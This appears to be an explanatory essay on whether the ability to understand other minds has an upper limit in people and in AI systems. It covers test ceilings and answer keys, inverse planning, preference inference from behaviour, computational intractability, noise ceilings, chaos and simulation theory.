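# Whether understanding of other minds has an upper limit, in humans and in machines

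## What it would mean for mindreading to have a ceiling

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings to other people, and to use them to explain or predict what those people do. A driver uses it when he sees a pedestrian at the kerb looking at a phone and infers that she probably hasn't noticed the car. Mindreading is the use of this ability on a particular occasion, and the target is the person whose mind is being read.

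People get better at mindreading through childhood and adolescence, and then average test scores level off. Researchers use the word "ceiling" for several different things, some of which have little to do with the mindreader's mind, so this levelling-off may not be a limit on how well any person or machine could understand someone else.

### Theory of mind, empathy and the false-belief task

The standard test of theory of mind is the false-belief task. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published its classic form in 1983, and Apperly, Devine and Butterfill retell it in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination* (2026). A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a green cupboard. When Maxi comes back and wants his chocolate, where will he look?

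Most people over four or five answer that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard, because he believes the chocolate is there. Younger children usually choose the green one, where it really is. The test works only if Maxi's belief is false. If he had watched his mother move the chocolate, a child could answer correctly by reporting where it was, without thinking about Maxi. *How do children overcome their pragmatic performance problems* (Schidelko, Proft and Rakoczy, 2022) describes the underlying ability as grasping that another person represents the world, and may represent it differently from the child.

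Theory of mind overlaps with empathy, which researchers still define differently, according to *The Development and Validation of the Empathy Components Questionnaire (ECQ)*. Many now divide it into cognitive empathy, which is knowing what another person feels or thinks, and affective empathy, which is sharing that feeling or being moved by it. *Brain activation during social cognition predicts everyday perspective-taking* gives an example of each. A person who becomes sad while comforting a sad friend shows affective empathy, and a person who guesses that a new colleague is shy and would like a tour of the office shows cognitive empathy. Someone can have much of one kind and little of the other, as when a con artist reads a victim well but shares few of the victim's feelings, which makes the deception easier.

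A limit on understanding other minds would be a limit on theory of mind and cognitive empathy, which involve working out what someone thinks or feels. Affective empathy instead involves sharing a feeling, and the response has to suit the other person's situation. According to *The Development and Validation of the Empathy Components Questionnaire (ECQ)*, a cheerful response to a friend who is upset at having lost all their money might not count as affective empathy.

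### Counting beliefs about beliefs

Maxi's story calls for a thought about one mental state. Other situations call for thoughts about mental states that have further mental states as their objects, and the number of states nested in this way is the order of the thought. Maxi's household can supply an example of each:

- Zero order: the chocolate is in the green cupboard.
- First order: Maxi *thinks* the chocolate is in the blue cupboard.
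- Second order: his mother *knows* that Maxi *thinks* the chocolate is in the blue cupboard.
- Third order: his sister *doubts* that their mother *knows* that Maxi *thinks* the chocolate is in the blue cupboard.

This count leaves out the mental state of the mindreader, the person thinking the whole sentence. Arslan, Hohenberger and Verbrugge (2017), in *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind*, count the same way. So does *Growing decision-making*, where "I think that you think that he thinks that another thinks x" is a third-order thought although it has four verbs of thinking. Other researchers include the mindreader's state, so their figure is one higher. Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, call "I think you believe that she knows" third-order. If the "I think" is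 not counted, the sentence is second-order, and their test covers orders one to five rather than two to six. A reader who misses this difference will credit people or machines with one more level than they have shown.

Schidelko and colleagues point out that mental states can in principle be nested without end. This makes order, the number of nested levels, attractive to anyone looking for a limit, because the scale has no top and something else must determine where people fail. But order measures only depth, so a third-order question about chocolate may be easier than the first-order question of why a friend has stopped calling.

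### Four things called a ceiling

The plateau is the age after which average performance stops rising. The average can stay flat while some adults improve and others decline. A plateau also does not show that people have reached the limit of what they could do. Most people's typing speed, for example, levels off long before their fingers reach any physical limit, because they type well enough for their purposes and stop trying to get faster.

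The best human performance lies above the plateau that adults reach on average, unless all adults are equally good. It is also harder to measure, because the best score in a study's sample is only a lower bound. The difference matters when someone calls a machine superhuman, since the machine may easily outperform the average person and still do worse than a gifted one.

A third use of the word concerns the top of a test's scale. If a test is so easy that many people score at or near the maximum, it cannot tell good from better, a fault known as a ceiling effect. False-belief tasks have it with children over six, Apperly and colleagues note. The arithmetic behind the fault is simple. In the most basic of the statistical models that psychologists use for test items, a person of ability θ (theta) answers an item of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

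P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

In a simple item response model, a person whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a one-half probability of answering correctly, and one more unit of ability raises that to 73 per cent. For a person already three units above the item, an extra unit raises the probability only from 95 to 98 per cent, which a short test will hardly detect. Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues (2014), in *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?*, applied models of this family to the answers of 729 people on the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, which asks about emotions in faces, pictures and social situations. The items were too easy to challenge people with high ability, and the test worked best at distinguishing among people with low ability. Because the items are so easy, a flat line of high scores on such a test provides almost no information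 about the people who took it.

Finally, the ceiling could mean the most that anyone could infer from the available evidence. A blurred photograph of a stranger supports only so many conclusions, however clever the viewer. *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities* notes, in discussing test design, that some targets give so few observable cues to a trait that a question about it becomes very difficult or unsolvable. No mindreader can beat this bound except by luck, so the best human performance must lie at or below it. A machine with the same evidence may have a lot of room to do better than people if they extract only a small part of what faces, words and actions reveal, but it has almost none if they already extract nearly all of it.

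### What might hold performance down

If mindreading has a real limit, and not just a maximum test score, that limit could lie in the mindreader, the evidence or the target.

Processing capacity is the most familiar candidate. Arslan and colleagues describe working memory, which holds information in use, as a bottleneck that reasoning must pass through one piece at a time. In a second-order version of the chocolate story, John puts chocolate in a drawer and Mary moves it to a toy box. John sees her do so, but Mary does not notice him watching. To say where Mary thinks John will look, a child has to work out that John knows about the toy box, that Mary does not know he knows, and that Mary remembers him using the drawer. The child has to hold each result in memory while working out the next, and may lose it. On their account, practice combines the steps into a single rule, which takes up less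 working memory. Training would therefore help by reducing the capacity the task requires, without increasing the child's capacity.

People may also be able to read minds more accurately than they usually do. Mindreading takes effort, and a rough guess about another person is often good enough. If lack of effort limits accuracy, then scores recorded under ordinary conditions understate what people can do, and rewarding accuracy should raise them.

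A mindreader can have enough ability and make enough effort but still lack evidence about the target. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, observes that people's behaviour shows only part of their rich mental lives. Apperly and colleagues take the point further with the example of a boy called Maxi. Nothing Maxi does on a given afternoon rules out that he believes his chocolate is in the blue cupboard every day except Thursdays. A mindreader dismisses that idea because of background assumptions about boys and cupboards. When those assumptions do not fit the target, only more evidence will reveal the error.

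The last possible source of a ceiling is the target, whose behaviour may be inconsistent. If a man drinks tea on 70 per cent of mornings and coffee on the rest, in no discernible pattern, nobody can expect to predict his choice correctly more than 70 per cent of the time. This limit is a noise ceiling, the best score any predictor could reach given how inconsistent the target's behaviour is. Observing him for a thousand more mornings would give a more exact estimate of the 70 per cent figure, but it would not make his next choice any easier to predict. Indeterminacy is a more fundamental limit than inconsistency. If Maxi prefers chocolate to toffee, toffee to liquorice and liquorice to chocolate, there may be no fact about which sweet he likes best for a mindreader to discover.

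These explanations lead to different expectations, and experiments can in principle tell them apart.

| What sets the limit | Training | Incentives | More data about the target | A non-human mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing capacity | Helps while it makes reasoning more economical, then stops helping | Little effect on people who are already trying | Little effect, and may overload the mindreader | Goes further if it can hold more in memory |
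| Effort and motivation | Helps if it makes mindreading less tiring | Scores rise | Little effect, because people leave it unused | Beats people at their usual effort, but not necessarily at their best |
| Evidence about the target | No effect once people use all the evidence they have | No effect, for the same reason | Scores rise | No advantage on the same evidence, an advantage if it has more |
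| Indeterminacy or inconsistency in the target | No effect | No effect | Better estimates of the odds, same limit | Stops where people stop |

In practice the limits operate together, and the tightest one hides the effects of the others. An experimenter who pays people to judge strangers from a five-second silent film may find that the money makes no difference. The film may have contained too little information for extra effort to help, so the result doesn't show what money would do if the same people had an hour of conversation to go on. A failed intervention shows that the factor it changed was not the tightest limit in that setting.

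Experience does not fit neatly into one row. Apperly and colleagues doubt that capacity and motivation are enough to explain why some people read minds better than others, and they attribute much of the difference to a person's history of dealing with others. That history is a kind of evidence about people in general, which training or a large enough library could supply.

*Meta-Accuracy of Very First Impressions* summarises the Realistic Accuracy Model, a scheme from research on first impressions in which accuracy depends on the perceiver, the target, the information and the trait being judged. Including the trait is useful because a limit on judging one kind of mental fact need not apply to another. *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities* reports that, at the start of a role-played negotiation, people judged a stranger's extraversion better than chance but not the stranger's neuroticism.

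### Who decides what the right answer is

Every test of mindreading needs an answer key, and the choice of key determines whether the test can detect better-than-human performance.

In the Maxi task, the logic of the story determines which answer is scored as correct. The story does not strictly entail that answer. Apperly and colleagues remark that Maxi might know his mother usually keeps food in the green cupboard, or might have arranged the move with her. Listeners ignore such possibilities because they know how stories of this sort work. Given these conventions, a test scored by logic can measure performance beyond the human range, because a computer program could write a story with beliefs nested ten deep and derive the correct answer even if no person could follow it. A high score would then show reliable deduction, which falls some way short of insight into a living person.

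Many tests for older children and adults instead use people's opinions to determine the correct answers, because the situations are too subtle for logic to settle. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, the test-taker sees a photograph of a person's eyes and picks the word that best describes the person. According to *Inferential Emotion Tracking reveals impaired context-based emotion processing*, the test's developers proposed the words, and a word became correct if five out of eight judges agreed on it. The Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test had a graded version of this method, in which an answer given by 75 per cent of respondents earned 0.75 of a point.

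An answer key based on the majority view penalises anyone who is right when the majority is wrong. If most people mistake fear for anger in ten of a hundred photographs, a perfect mindreader scores 90, while someone who always gives the majority answer scores 100. A machine could still outscore nearly every individual on such a test, because individuals stray from the majority view through carelessness and chance. Its high score would show only that it agrees with people more consistently than they agree with one another.

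Scoring the test against experts' answers instead of the public's makes little difference. Fiori and colleagues found correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between expert and majority scoring on the test's main parts. The test's creators came to accept part of the criticism. In *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the worry that consensus may fail to identify people who are particularly adept. For the revised test, they gave eight psychologists manuals of the relevant research, had them discuss their disagreements, and dropped the items that still lacked a clear answer. This probably makes the test a sounder measure of ordinary ability, but it also removes the questions that experts cannot settle, on which an exceptional mindreader could have shown the most skill.

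In studies of empathic accuracy, people infer what a target was thinking or feeling, and researchers compare the inferences with the target's own report. Because the answer key doesn't come from onlookers, their skill doesn't limit the score, and the test could show that a machine did better than every person. But targets are fallible. They may answer idiosyncratically, which is one reason Mayer and colleagues give for discarding this method, and they may describe themselves as they would like to be. They may also fail to recognize their own feelings, so an observer who understood a man's jealousy before he admitted it to himself would lose marks.

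Someone can also match the target's report well without knowing the target. *Intrapersonal Behavioral Coordination and Expressive Accuracy During First Impressions* combines self-reports with reports from people close to the target. It distinguishes normative accuracy (knowing how the target resembles the average person) from distinctive accuracy (knowing how the target differs). Someone who has never met the target can achieve high normative accuracy by describing the average person.

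The remaining kind of key is what the target did, such as which move she made in a game or whether she returned a call. This key can also measure performance above the human level, up to the noise ceiling. But one can predict behavior correctly without thinking about a mind. A supermarket can tell from old receipts that a customer will buy cat food on Friday, with no idea of what she believes or wants.

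*A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* adopts the psychologist David Funder's assumption that there is an objective truth about the person being judged, and that researchers approach it best by combining criteria such as agreement with that person, agreement between observers and successful prediction of behaviour. Apperly and colleagues dispute the idea that better mindreading is simply more accurate mindreading. On Funder's assumption, though, a machine that beat the best human judges at both matching people's self-reports and predicting their behaviour would have a strong claim to understand them better, even if it scored below the average person on a test whose correct answers were set by majority opinion.

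## Theoretical limits on knowing another mind

A mindreader infers someone's beliefs and desires from what they do, but very different beliefs and desires can lead to the same act. A woman who walks past a café may dislike its coffee, think it is closed, or be late for a meeting. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one explanation. If she walks past every day for a month, including days when she has nothing to do, being late for a meeting no longer explains her behavior. It is less clear that enough observation would leave only one explanation.

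### Inverse planning

Cognitive scientists have a formal version of this backward reasoning. A person who is planning starts from a goal and some beliefs about the world and works out what to do. In inverse planning, an observer takes each goal the target might have, estimates how likely someone with that goal would be to act as the target did, and favours the goals that make the act likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts the steps together:

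P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal).

The left side is the probability of the goal after the observer has seen the action, and the last term is the probability the observer gave that goal beforehand. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer then scales the results to add up to one.

Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, use an example with three restaurants. A simulated diner starts in a room from which it can see an open Chinese restaurant. It walks on until it can see the Japanese restaurant, finds that one closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. Imagine an observer who considers only two possibilities, that the diner likes Japanese food best or that it likes Chinese food best, and who thinks them equally likely. If nine in ten lovers of Japanese food would make the detour, and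 one in ten lovers of Chinese food, the detour raises the probability that the diner prefers Japanese food to

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

Turning back changes little, because both kinds of diner would settle for Chinese food if they found the Japanese restaurant closed. An observer who noted only where the diner ate, and ignored what it could see, would probably get its favourite food wrong.

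In one experiment, GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, wrote twenty hypotheses about a diner's tastes, each starting with a probability of 5 per cent. When asked directly for its conclusion, the model gave a probability of 1.2 per cent to the ranking that best fits the diner's walk (Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican). When the model instead estimated how a diner with each set of tastes would act, and the procedure combined those estimates by Bayes' rule, the probability rose to 48.4 per cent. The formula clearly helped GPT-4o, though newer models may need less help.

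To use the formula, an observer needs a value for P(action | goal), which requires an assumption about how sensibly people pursue their goals. A common assumption is noisy rationality, under which the target picks an action with probability proportional to e^(value), where the value measures how well the action serves the goal. Better actions are then more likely, and mistakes are random. But people also repeat the same mistakes. If a man wants to give up smoking but lights a cigarette every evening, an observer who assumes noisy rationality will infer that he wants to smoke, and will become more confident of this with each further evening.

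### Desires that behaviour cannot reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn about a person's desires without assuming anything about the person's rationality. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. They call this complete pattern of behaviour a policy, π. In their model, a reward function R scores how much the person wants each thing, and a planner *p* turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function fit the person if *p*(R) = π.

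Suppose a father plays chess with his daughter on Sundays and usually wins, but occasionally blunders. At least four pairs of a goal and a way of pursuing it fit his games equally well.

| Planner and reward | What it would mean for the father |
|---|---|
| A sensible planner *p* with reward R | He wants to win, and plays well but imperfectly |
| The reversed planner −*p* with reward −R | He wants to lose, and always works against his own wishes |
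| An indifferent planner with no reward | He wants nothing, and would make these moves whatever he wanted |
| A greedy planner with a reward for behaving according to π | At each turn he wants to make exactly the move he makes, blunders included |

For any behaviour and any set of desires, some planner produces that behaviour when given those desires. This is true because a planner can ignore the desires it is given and produce the behaviour anyway.

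Preferring the simplest explanation does not let the observer rule out the three seemingly absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write it out. Every pair of planner and reward that fits must contain enough information to generate the father's moves. The indifferent and greedy explanations contain almost nothing else, so they are among the simplest that fit. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward takes only a few more characters, so the explanation that the father wants to lose is about as simple as the explanation that he wants to win. A contrived programming language could give any favoured explanation a short program, but the result holds for languages in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short.

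The sensible explanation of a person's behavior is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to spell out the person's biases. For example, people will pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper's desires would have to include how much of each price was due to bias. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about length as a conjecture, supported by evidence that people in different cultures, and even the same person on different occasions, disagree about what is rational.

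This argument doesn't limit prediction, since the observer could predict everything from the start. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this to two scientific theories that always make the same predictions, so it makes no practical difference which one a scientist uses. But which desires the target has does matter once someone acts on the target's behalf. For example, a daughter who wants to please her father should let him win if he wants to win and beat him if he wants to lose.

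People constantly attribute desires to one another, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they could not have learned from observing behaviour alone. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A machine would need the same assumptions. It could learn them from the many descriptions of motives that people have written, provided that its designers treat those descriptions as evidence of motives, which is already a normative assumption. Such a machine might apply the human assumptions more consistently than any person does. If it departed from them, the target's behaviour could not show whether it had detected something people miss or made a mistake.

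Evidence from the brain might narrow the choice. A recording that showed the father comparing moves and rejecting the losing ones would be strong evidence against the idea that he wants nothing. It is harder to see what recording would settle whether a dieter who eats a slice of cake has made a mistake or changed his mind.

### The cost of exact inference

Even with the right assumptions, a mindreader still has to do the calculation, and cognitive scientists have long suspected that doing it exactly is intractable, meaning that the work grows too fast for any realistic mind to finish. Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016) proved this for a formal model in *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind*. In their model, the task is to determine whether a statement about belief, such as "Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the blue cupboard", is true after a series of observed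 actions in a given starting situation.

The model represents uncertainty as a set of possible worlds. When an onlooker may have misperceived an event, the mindreader has to combine each world with each event that might have taken place. If every action could be any of *e* events, the number of worlds can grow by a factor of *e* at each step, or eᵘ after *u* steps. With four possible events, one world can become more than a million after ten steps.

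Van de Pol and colleagues prove that the general problem is PSPACE-complete. This places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time, and computer scientists generally believe that no program solves all such problems quickly. In this model the problem is hard even when the statement concerns a single belief, although many psychologists had blamed the difficulty on the nesting of mental states. People may still struggle with deep nesting for other reasons, such as limited working memory. Van de Pol and colleagues found one tractable case, in which there are few events and few steps. A published formalisation of the false-belief task uses at most four events per action, but nobody has established that everyday situations involve so few.

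A machine faces the same obstacle, but reaches it later. If each step multiplies the work by four, a computer a million times faster than a person can complete about ten more steps in the same time. So a machine would have an advantage on exact inference, but a much smaller one than its speed suggests.

Neither people nor machines have to be exact, however. Many earlier programs that inferred goals had to solve a whole planning problem for every goal the target might have. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) describes a method that needs less computation because it keeps a limited set of guesses and extends them step by step as the target acts. It also allows for targets who plan only a little way ahead. People also seem to approximate. In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018), participants guessed where a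 robot was heading. As the task became more complex, their guesses grew less like those of full inverse planning but still matched a model with an added bias about how predictable plans are. A machine that reasoned more fully than people might therefore disagree with them more often, and score lower on tests judged by human opinion.

A Bayesian model can only compare the explanations on its list, so it cannot identify one that was left off, however well that explanation fits. In most of these models the researcher writes the list by hand, which works for explaining a choice among three restaurants but not for explaining behavior in a marriage. Gelpí and colleagues instead use a language model to generate the candidates, which draws on the many motives that people have described in writing.

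### What counts as success

Missing evidence and the need for assumptions both affect what counts as reading a mind well. In the 2025 preprint *Mindreading is an Asynchronous Joint Activity*, Apperly, Devine and Butterfill argue that mindreading should be judged by whether other people would recognise its attributions as plausible and appropriate, rather than by its accuracy.

They draw this conclusion from the work of the philosopher Donald Davidson, who thought there are facts about people's mental states just as there are facts about their weight. For Davidson, a person's beliefs and desires have to form a rational pattern. The beliefs must be consistent, for instance, and the person and the mindreader must agree about what is evidence for what. That structure makes it possible in principle to discover a person's mental states by observation, and a better mindreader is one who gets closer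 to the facts.

Apperly and colleagues raise two difficulties with Davidson's method. First, it needs a potentially infinite number of observations, whereas real mindreaders have only a handful and fill the gaps with background assumptions, as in the case of Maxi and Thursdays. Second, it needs a perfectly rational target. If Maxi's preferences among sweets are circular, a mindreader has to decide which choice was the mistake, and the assumption of rationality doesn't determine which. They conclude that one set of assumptions is better than another largely because it is an advantage to share assumptions with the people around you, including the target.

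The shortage of observations doesn't seem enough to support this conclusion, because anyone who suspects that Maxi has odd beliefs about Thursdays can watch where he looks on Thursday. Irrational targets pose a more serious difficulty, because no number of observations can remove it. Armstrong and Mindermann formally state a similar problem, in which the same behaviour fits different combinations of desire and error.

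Apperly and colleagues compare mindreading to choosing a present. Bruno, a secretary, buys opera tickets for his head of department, Tulip, on behalf of the office. He is confident that she would have liked a wine-tasting class even more, but drawing attention to her taste for alcohol might embarrass her among colleagues who do not drink. The opera is the better gift because everyone can see that it is suitable. But the example works only if Tulip really would have preferred the class, which is a fact about her that does not depend on what the office would accept. Bruno has to be right about her preference before he can tactfully choose something else.

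Their account has considerable merit as a description of how people manage to understand each other. They suggest that a mindreader rules out impossible thoughts (Anna Karenina cannot have opinions about smartphones), brings to mind a few plausible ones, and picks the most suitable. What comes to mind depends on years of conversation, through which people have gradually come to think about similar things in similar ways. This would explain how strangers often reach the same interpretation from little evidence.

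Whether a machine could be "better than human" depends on which of these standards applies. On Davidson's view the phrase has a clear sense, because the facts about a mind do not depend on how well anyone has guessed them. He accepted that some indeterminacy remains, but compared it to the choice between grams and ounces. A superhuman mindreader would still have to share enough of our standards of evidence to find the pattern in what we do.

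On the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view, as Apperly and colleagues describe it, mental states are an interpretation we place on behaviour, and our attributions are accurate if they predict that behaviour successfully. A machine would then be better than people at understanding a target if its attributions predicted more of the target's behaviour. We cannot choose among the four explanations of the father's chess by prediction alone, but Dennett's interpreter begins by treating the target as a rational agent, which rules out the strangest of them.

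Apperly and colleagues suggest that the best attribution may be the one a group, including the target, would agree on "given sufficient time to discuss it". If they are right, a machine could still surpass every individual person. It might propose an interpretation of a family quarrel that no member had thought of but that all of them came to accept after an evening's argument. But it could not be right about something the group would never accept. Suppose a man hides a grudge against his brother until he dies, and leaves no trace of it. A machine that detected the grudge from his voice would have found out something true, and it would be strange to deny that it had read his mind well just because nobody would ever believe it.

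### Noise, chaos and defiance

The noise ceiling was easy to find for the man who drinks tea on 70 per cent of mornings, because the odds were given. Researchers seldom know the odds, but they can estimate them by asking a person the same questions twice.

Say that a woman answers a long list of yes-or-no questions, answers it again a fortnight later, and gives the same reply to 80 per cent. Assume that she has a favoured reply to each question, that she gives it with the same probability *p* every time, and that her second answer does not depend on her first. Her two answers agree if she gives the favoured reply twice, with probability p², or the other reply twice, with probability (1 − p)². Therefore

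p² + (1 − p)² = 0.8, which gives p = (1 + √0.6) / 2 ≈ 0.89.

Suppose a person gives her favoured reply to a question 89 per cent of the time on average. A predictor who knew all her favoured replies would be right that often. Her own first set of answers would predict her second set only 80 per cent of the time, because about 11 per cent of the first answers were already departures from her usual view. A machine can therefore predict her better than her earlier answers do without any deep insight into her, since it may only have averaged out the noise in those answers. Even a flawless predictor could not count on a perfect score. It would get all of twenty questions right about one time in eleven, and all of a hundred about six times in a million.

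The figure of 89 per cent assumes that she is equally unsettled about everything. She might instead have fixed views on 60 per cent of the questions and answer the rest as if by tossing a coin. She would still repeat 80 per cent of her answers (all of the 60 and half of the 40), but the best possible predictor would also score 80 per cent, no better than using her earlier answers as the prediction. If the answers are independent, a retest score of 80 per cent puts the ceiling on prediction between 80 and 89 per cent.

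Independence can also fail. If she remembers her first answers and repeats them to be consistent, the retest makes her views look more settled than they are. If her answers vary with how well she slept, a predictor who knows how she slept can do better than one who does not, and may exceed 89 per cent. A noise ceiling applies to a given body of evidence, and some apparent noise may have a measurable cause.

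There are physical reasons to think that some of another mind will always be unknowable. Heninger and Johnson (2023) base their argument on chaos theory in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, halving the initial error extends useful prediction by one day, and measuring a thousand times more precisely extends it by about ten. This is why weather forecasts become worse than historical averages after roughly ten days. Greater intelligence cannot remove the uncertainty, because no instrument measures perfectly and quantum physics rules out perfect precision.

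Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave either chaotically or stably. They accept that it is an open question whether chaos in the brain lets tiny disturbances affect thoughts and actions, but they think it likely that some important aspects of human behaviour are unpredictable in principle.

Even if chaos limits how well we can predict another mind, it may leave most mindreading unaffected. Forecasters cannot tell whether it will rain on a given day next spring, but they can tell that July will be warmer than January, and Heninger and Johnson agree that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable. Similarly, a friend may know that a man is grieving without being able to predict his words. Prediction is harder when the statistics themselves shift unpredictably, as they might when a chance meeting changes the course of a life.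 Chaos gives a reason to expect a ceiling on accuracy below 100 per cent, but it does not show how far below, or how close people already are to it.

A target can also defeat a prediction on purpose. Suppose a man choosing between tea and coffee always orders the one he is told he won't. No prediction announced to him can be right, even if the predictor knows his rule. The predictor can still predict his order correctly if he doesn't hear the prediction. In the 1960s the philosopher Michael Scriven imagined a harder case, in which the target is never told the prediction but has the same information and computing power as the predictor, works the prediction out for himself and does the opposite. Critics replied that the predictor and the target cannot both have time to finish, since each has to complete a calculation that includes the other's.

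The neuroscientist Donald MacKay argued in the same decade that this problem arises even when the target isn't trying to defy the prediction. Believing a prediction about yourself changes your brain, so a forecast based on its earlier state may no longer hold once you accept it. This limits what a predictor, human or machine, can truthfully tell the target.

An announced prediction can still come true if the person's reaction to it produces the predicted outcome. If a donor who hears that he will give £x responds by giving £(10 − x), a forecast of £5 is correct. Whenever the response varies smoothly with the forecast and both stay within the same range, at least one forecast will fulfil itself. A choice between tea and coffee has no midpoint, so a customer who always orders the opposite of what is predicted will make any announced prediction false.

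### Whether a mindreader must resemble the target

People may have a way around some of these difficulties that other minds lack. According to simulation theory, we understand others by using our own minds as models. To guess how a colleague feels after missing a train by one minute, you imagine missing it yourself, notice how you feel, and attribute that feeling to her. You don't need a theory of disappointment, because your mind already works in roughly the way hers does. The philosopher Jane Heal suggested that simulation might avoid the intractable calculations that trouble other accounts, much as someone can find out what a calculator will display by pressing the same keys on another calculator.

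A mind very unlike ours may still be able to understand a person, because simulation is not the only way to do so. Meteorologists predict storms without resembling them, and the inverse planners described above reach sensible conclusions about a diner although they have never experienced hunger. Apperly and colleagues object that defenders of simulation theory appeal to "relevant similarity" between people without explaining how shared biology or experience produces it. Two people with very similar brains may react quite differently to missing a train if one of them is on the way to a funeral.

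Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that a mindreader must share assumptions with its target about what people want and how they make mistakes. A machine could in principle hold these assumptions without being built like a person.

People seem to find it harder to understand those who are very different from them. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, introduced the term "double empathy problem". Autistic people often struggle to understand non-autistic people, and researchers had usually attributed this to a deficit in the autistic person. Milton pointed out that non-autistic people also struggle to understand autistic people, and argued that the failure arises between two people who experience the world very differently. An AI system would presumably differ from any human far more than two humans differ from each other.

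The system would not necessarily do worse than people. A non-autistic person tends to rely on their own life to understand others. A machine trained on accounts by both autistic and non-autistic writers would have material about each group, and no childhood of its own to generalize from. But it might not use that material well, because most of the accounts would come from non-autistic writers.

Another argument that understanding requires similarity concerns feeling. Someone who has never grieved can learn that bereaved people sleep badly, avoid certain songs and resent cheerful advice, but may still not know what grief is like. If that knowledge requires having felt something similar, a machine without feelings would never have it. This would be a serious limit on one kind of understanding, perhaps the kind people most want from a friend. But it need not lower any test score, because a mindreader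 can match a widow's own report of her thoughts, or predict what she will do on the anniversary of his death, without having felt anything. People often understand each other this way too. For example, a midwife who has never given birth can know well what a woman in labour wants.

A mind unlike the one it is trying to understand might even have an advantage, because simulation has a characteristic error. People who use themselves as the model tend to attribute to others what only they know or like. For example, they may choose a present that they would enjoy themselves. A mind with no tastes of its own would not make that mistake, but it could easily make a different one. Apperly and colleagues warn that relying on general knowledge about types of people leads to systematic bias. A machine that learned from millions of people might assume too readily that each person it tries to understand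 is typical.

### How much room there is above human intuition

*The Flatland Fallacy* (Jolly and Chang, 2018) is named after Edwin Abbott's story about creatures who live in a plane. When a sphere passes through their world, they see a circle that grows and then shrinks, and don't realize it is a slice of something larger. Jolly and Chang argue that psychologists make a similar mistake when they explain emotion, morality or decision-making with theories that have only two dimensions or two processes. Such theories feel satisfying because they are as much as a human mind can comfortably hold.

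Their main complaint is about scientific theories, but some of their evidence concerns everyday judgement. People assessing a patient, a student or a criminal use a handful of facts, give some of them too much weight and ignore the rest. Statistical formulas that combine more of the facts have long been recommended instead. If intuition about people generally works this way, a machine that kept track of hundreds of features could detect patterns in a person that no human can.

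Using few dimensions can be reasonable, however. Many facts about a person overlap, so the fourth or fifth adds little to the first three. Extra detail can also mislead a judge who has little experience with it. Twenty yes-or-no facts have just over a million (2²⁰) possible combinations, and nobody meets enough people to learn what each combination means. A sensible person therefore considers a few facts and ignores the rest. A machine with records of many millions of people has less reason to ignore facts if their combinations matter. But if each fact adds its own small amount to the prediction, twenty weights are enough, and the machine's advantage over a careful human judge may be modest.

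Kaj Sotala considers the same issue for expertise in general in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016). He accepts that predictions become more uncertain the further ahead they reach, and that computing power cannot remove this uncertainty. But the limit on prediction need not be close to human ability. Human brains have to fit through the birth canal and run on little energy, and it would be a strange coincidence if the most useful amount of intelligence were also the most that these constraints allow.

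Some of Sotala's evidence comes from a forecasting tournament about world events. The best participants were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead, so most forecasters were much less accurate than the evidence allowed. Sotala also cited research suggesting that people's mental simulations usually contain about three causes and six steps, perhaps because working memory holds no more. A machine could run larger simulations. The tournament didn't test judgements about individuals, so it provides no direct evidence about mindreading. Still, Sotala expected that predicting individuals might develop as weather forecasting did, from mostly guesswork into a science, through better theory and instruments.

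He also thinks people fall short in understanding one another because skill needs feedback. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether they were right. A classification of professions that Sotala reproduces lists clinical psychologists, counsellors, personnel selectors and parole officers among those in which experience produces little expertise, and in such work the answers often come late or never. In ordinary life, too, we rarely find out what somebody was thinking. A machine could practise on recorded conversations by predicting each reply and checking it against the record, millions of times. That would teach it a great deal about what people say next, but the recordings would give it no way to check its guesses about the thoughts they kept to themselves.

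## Studies of mindreading from childhood to old age

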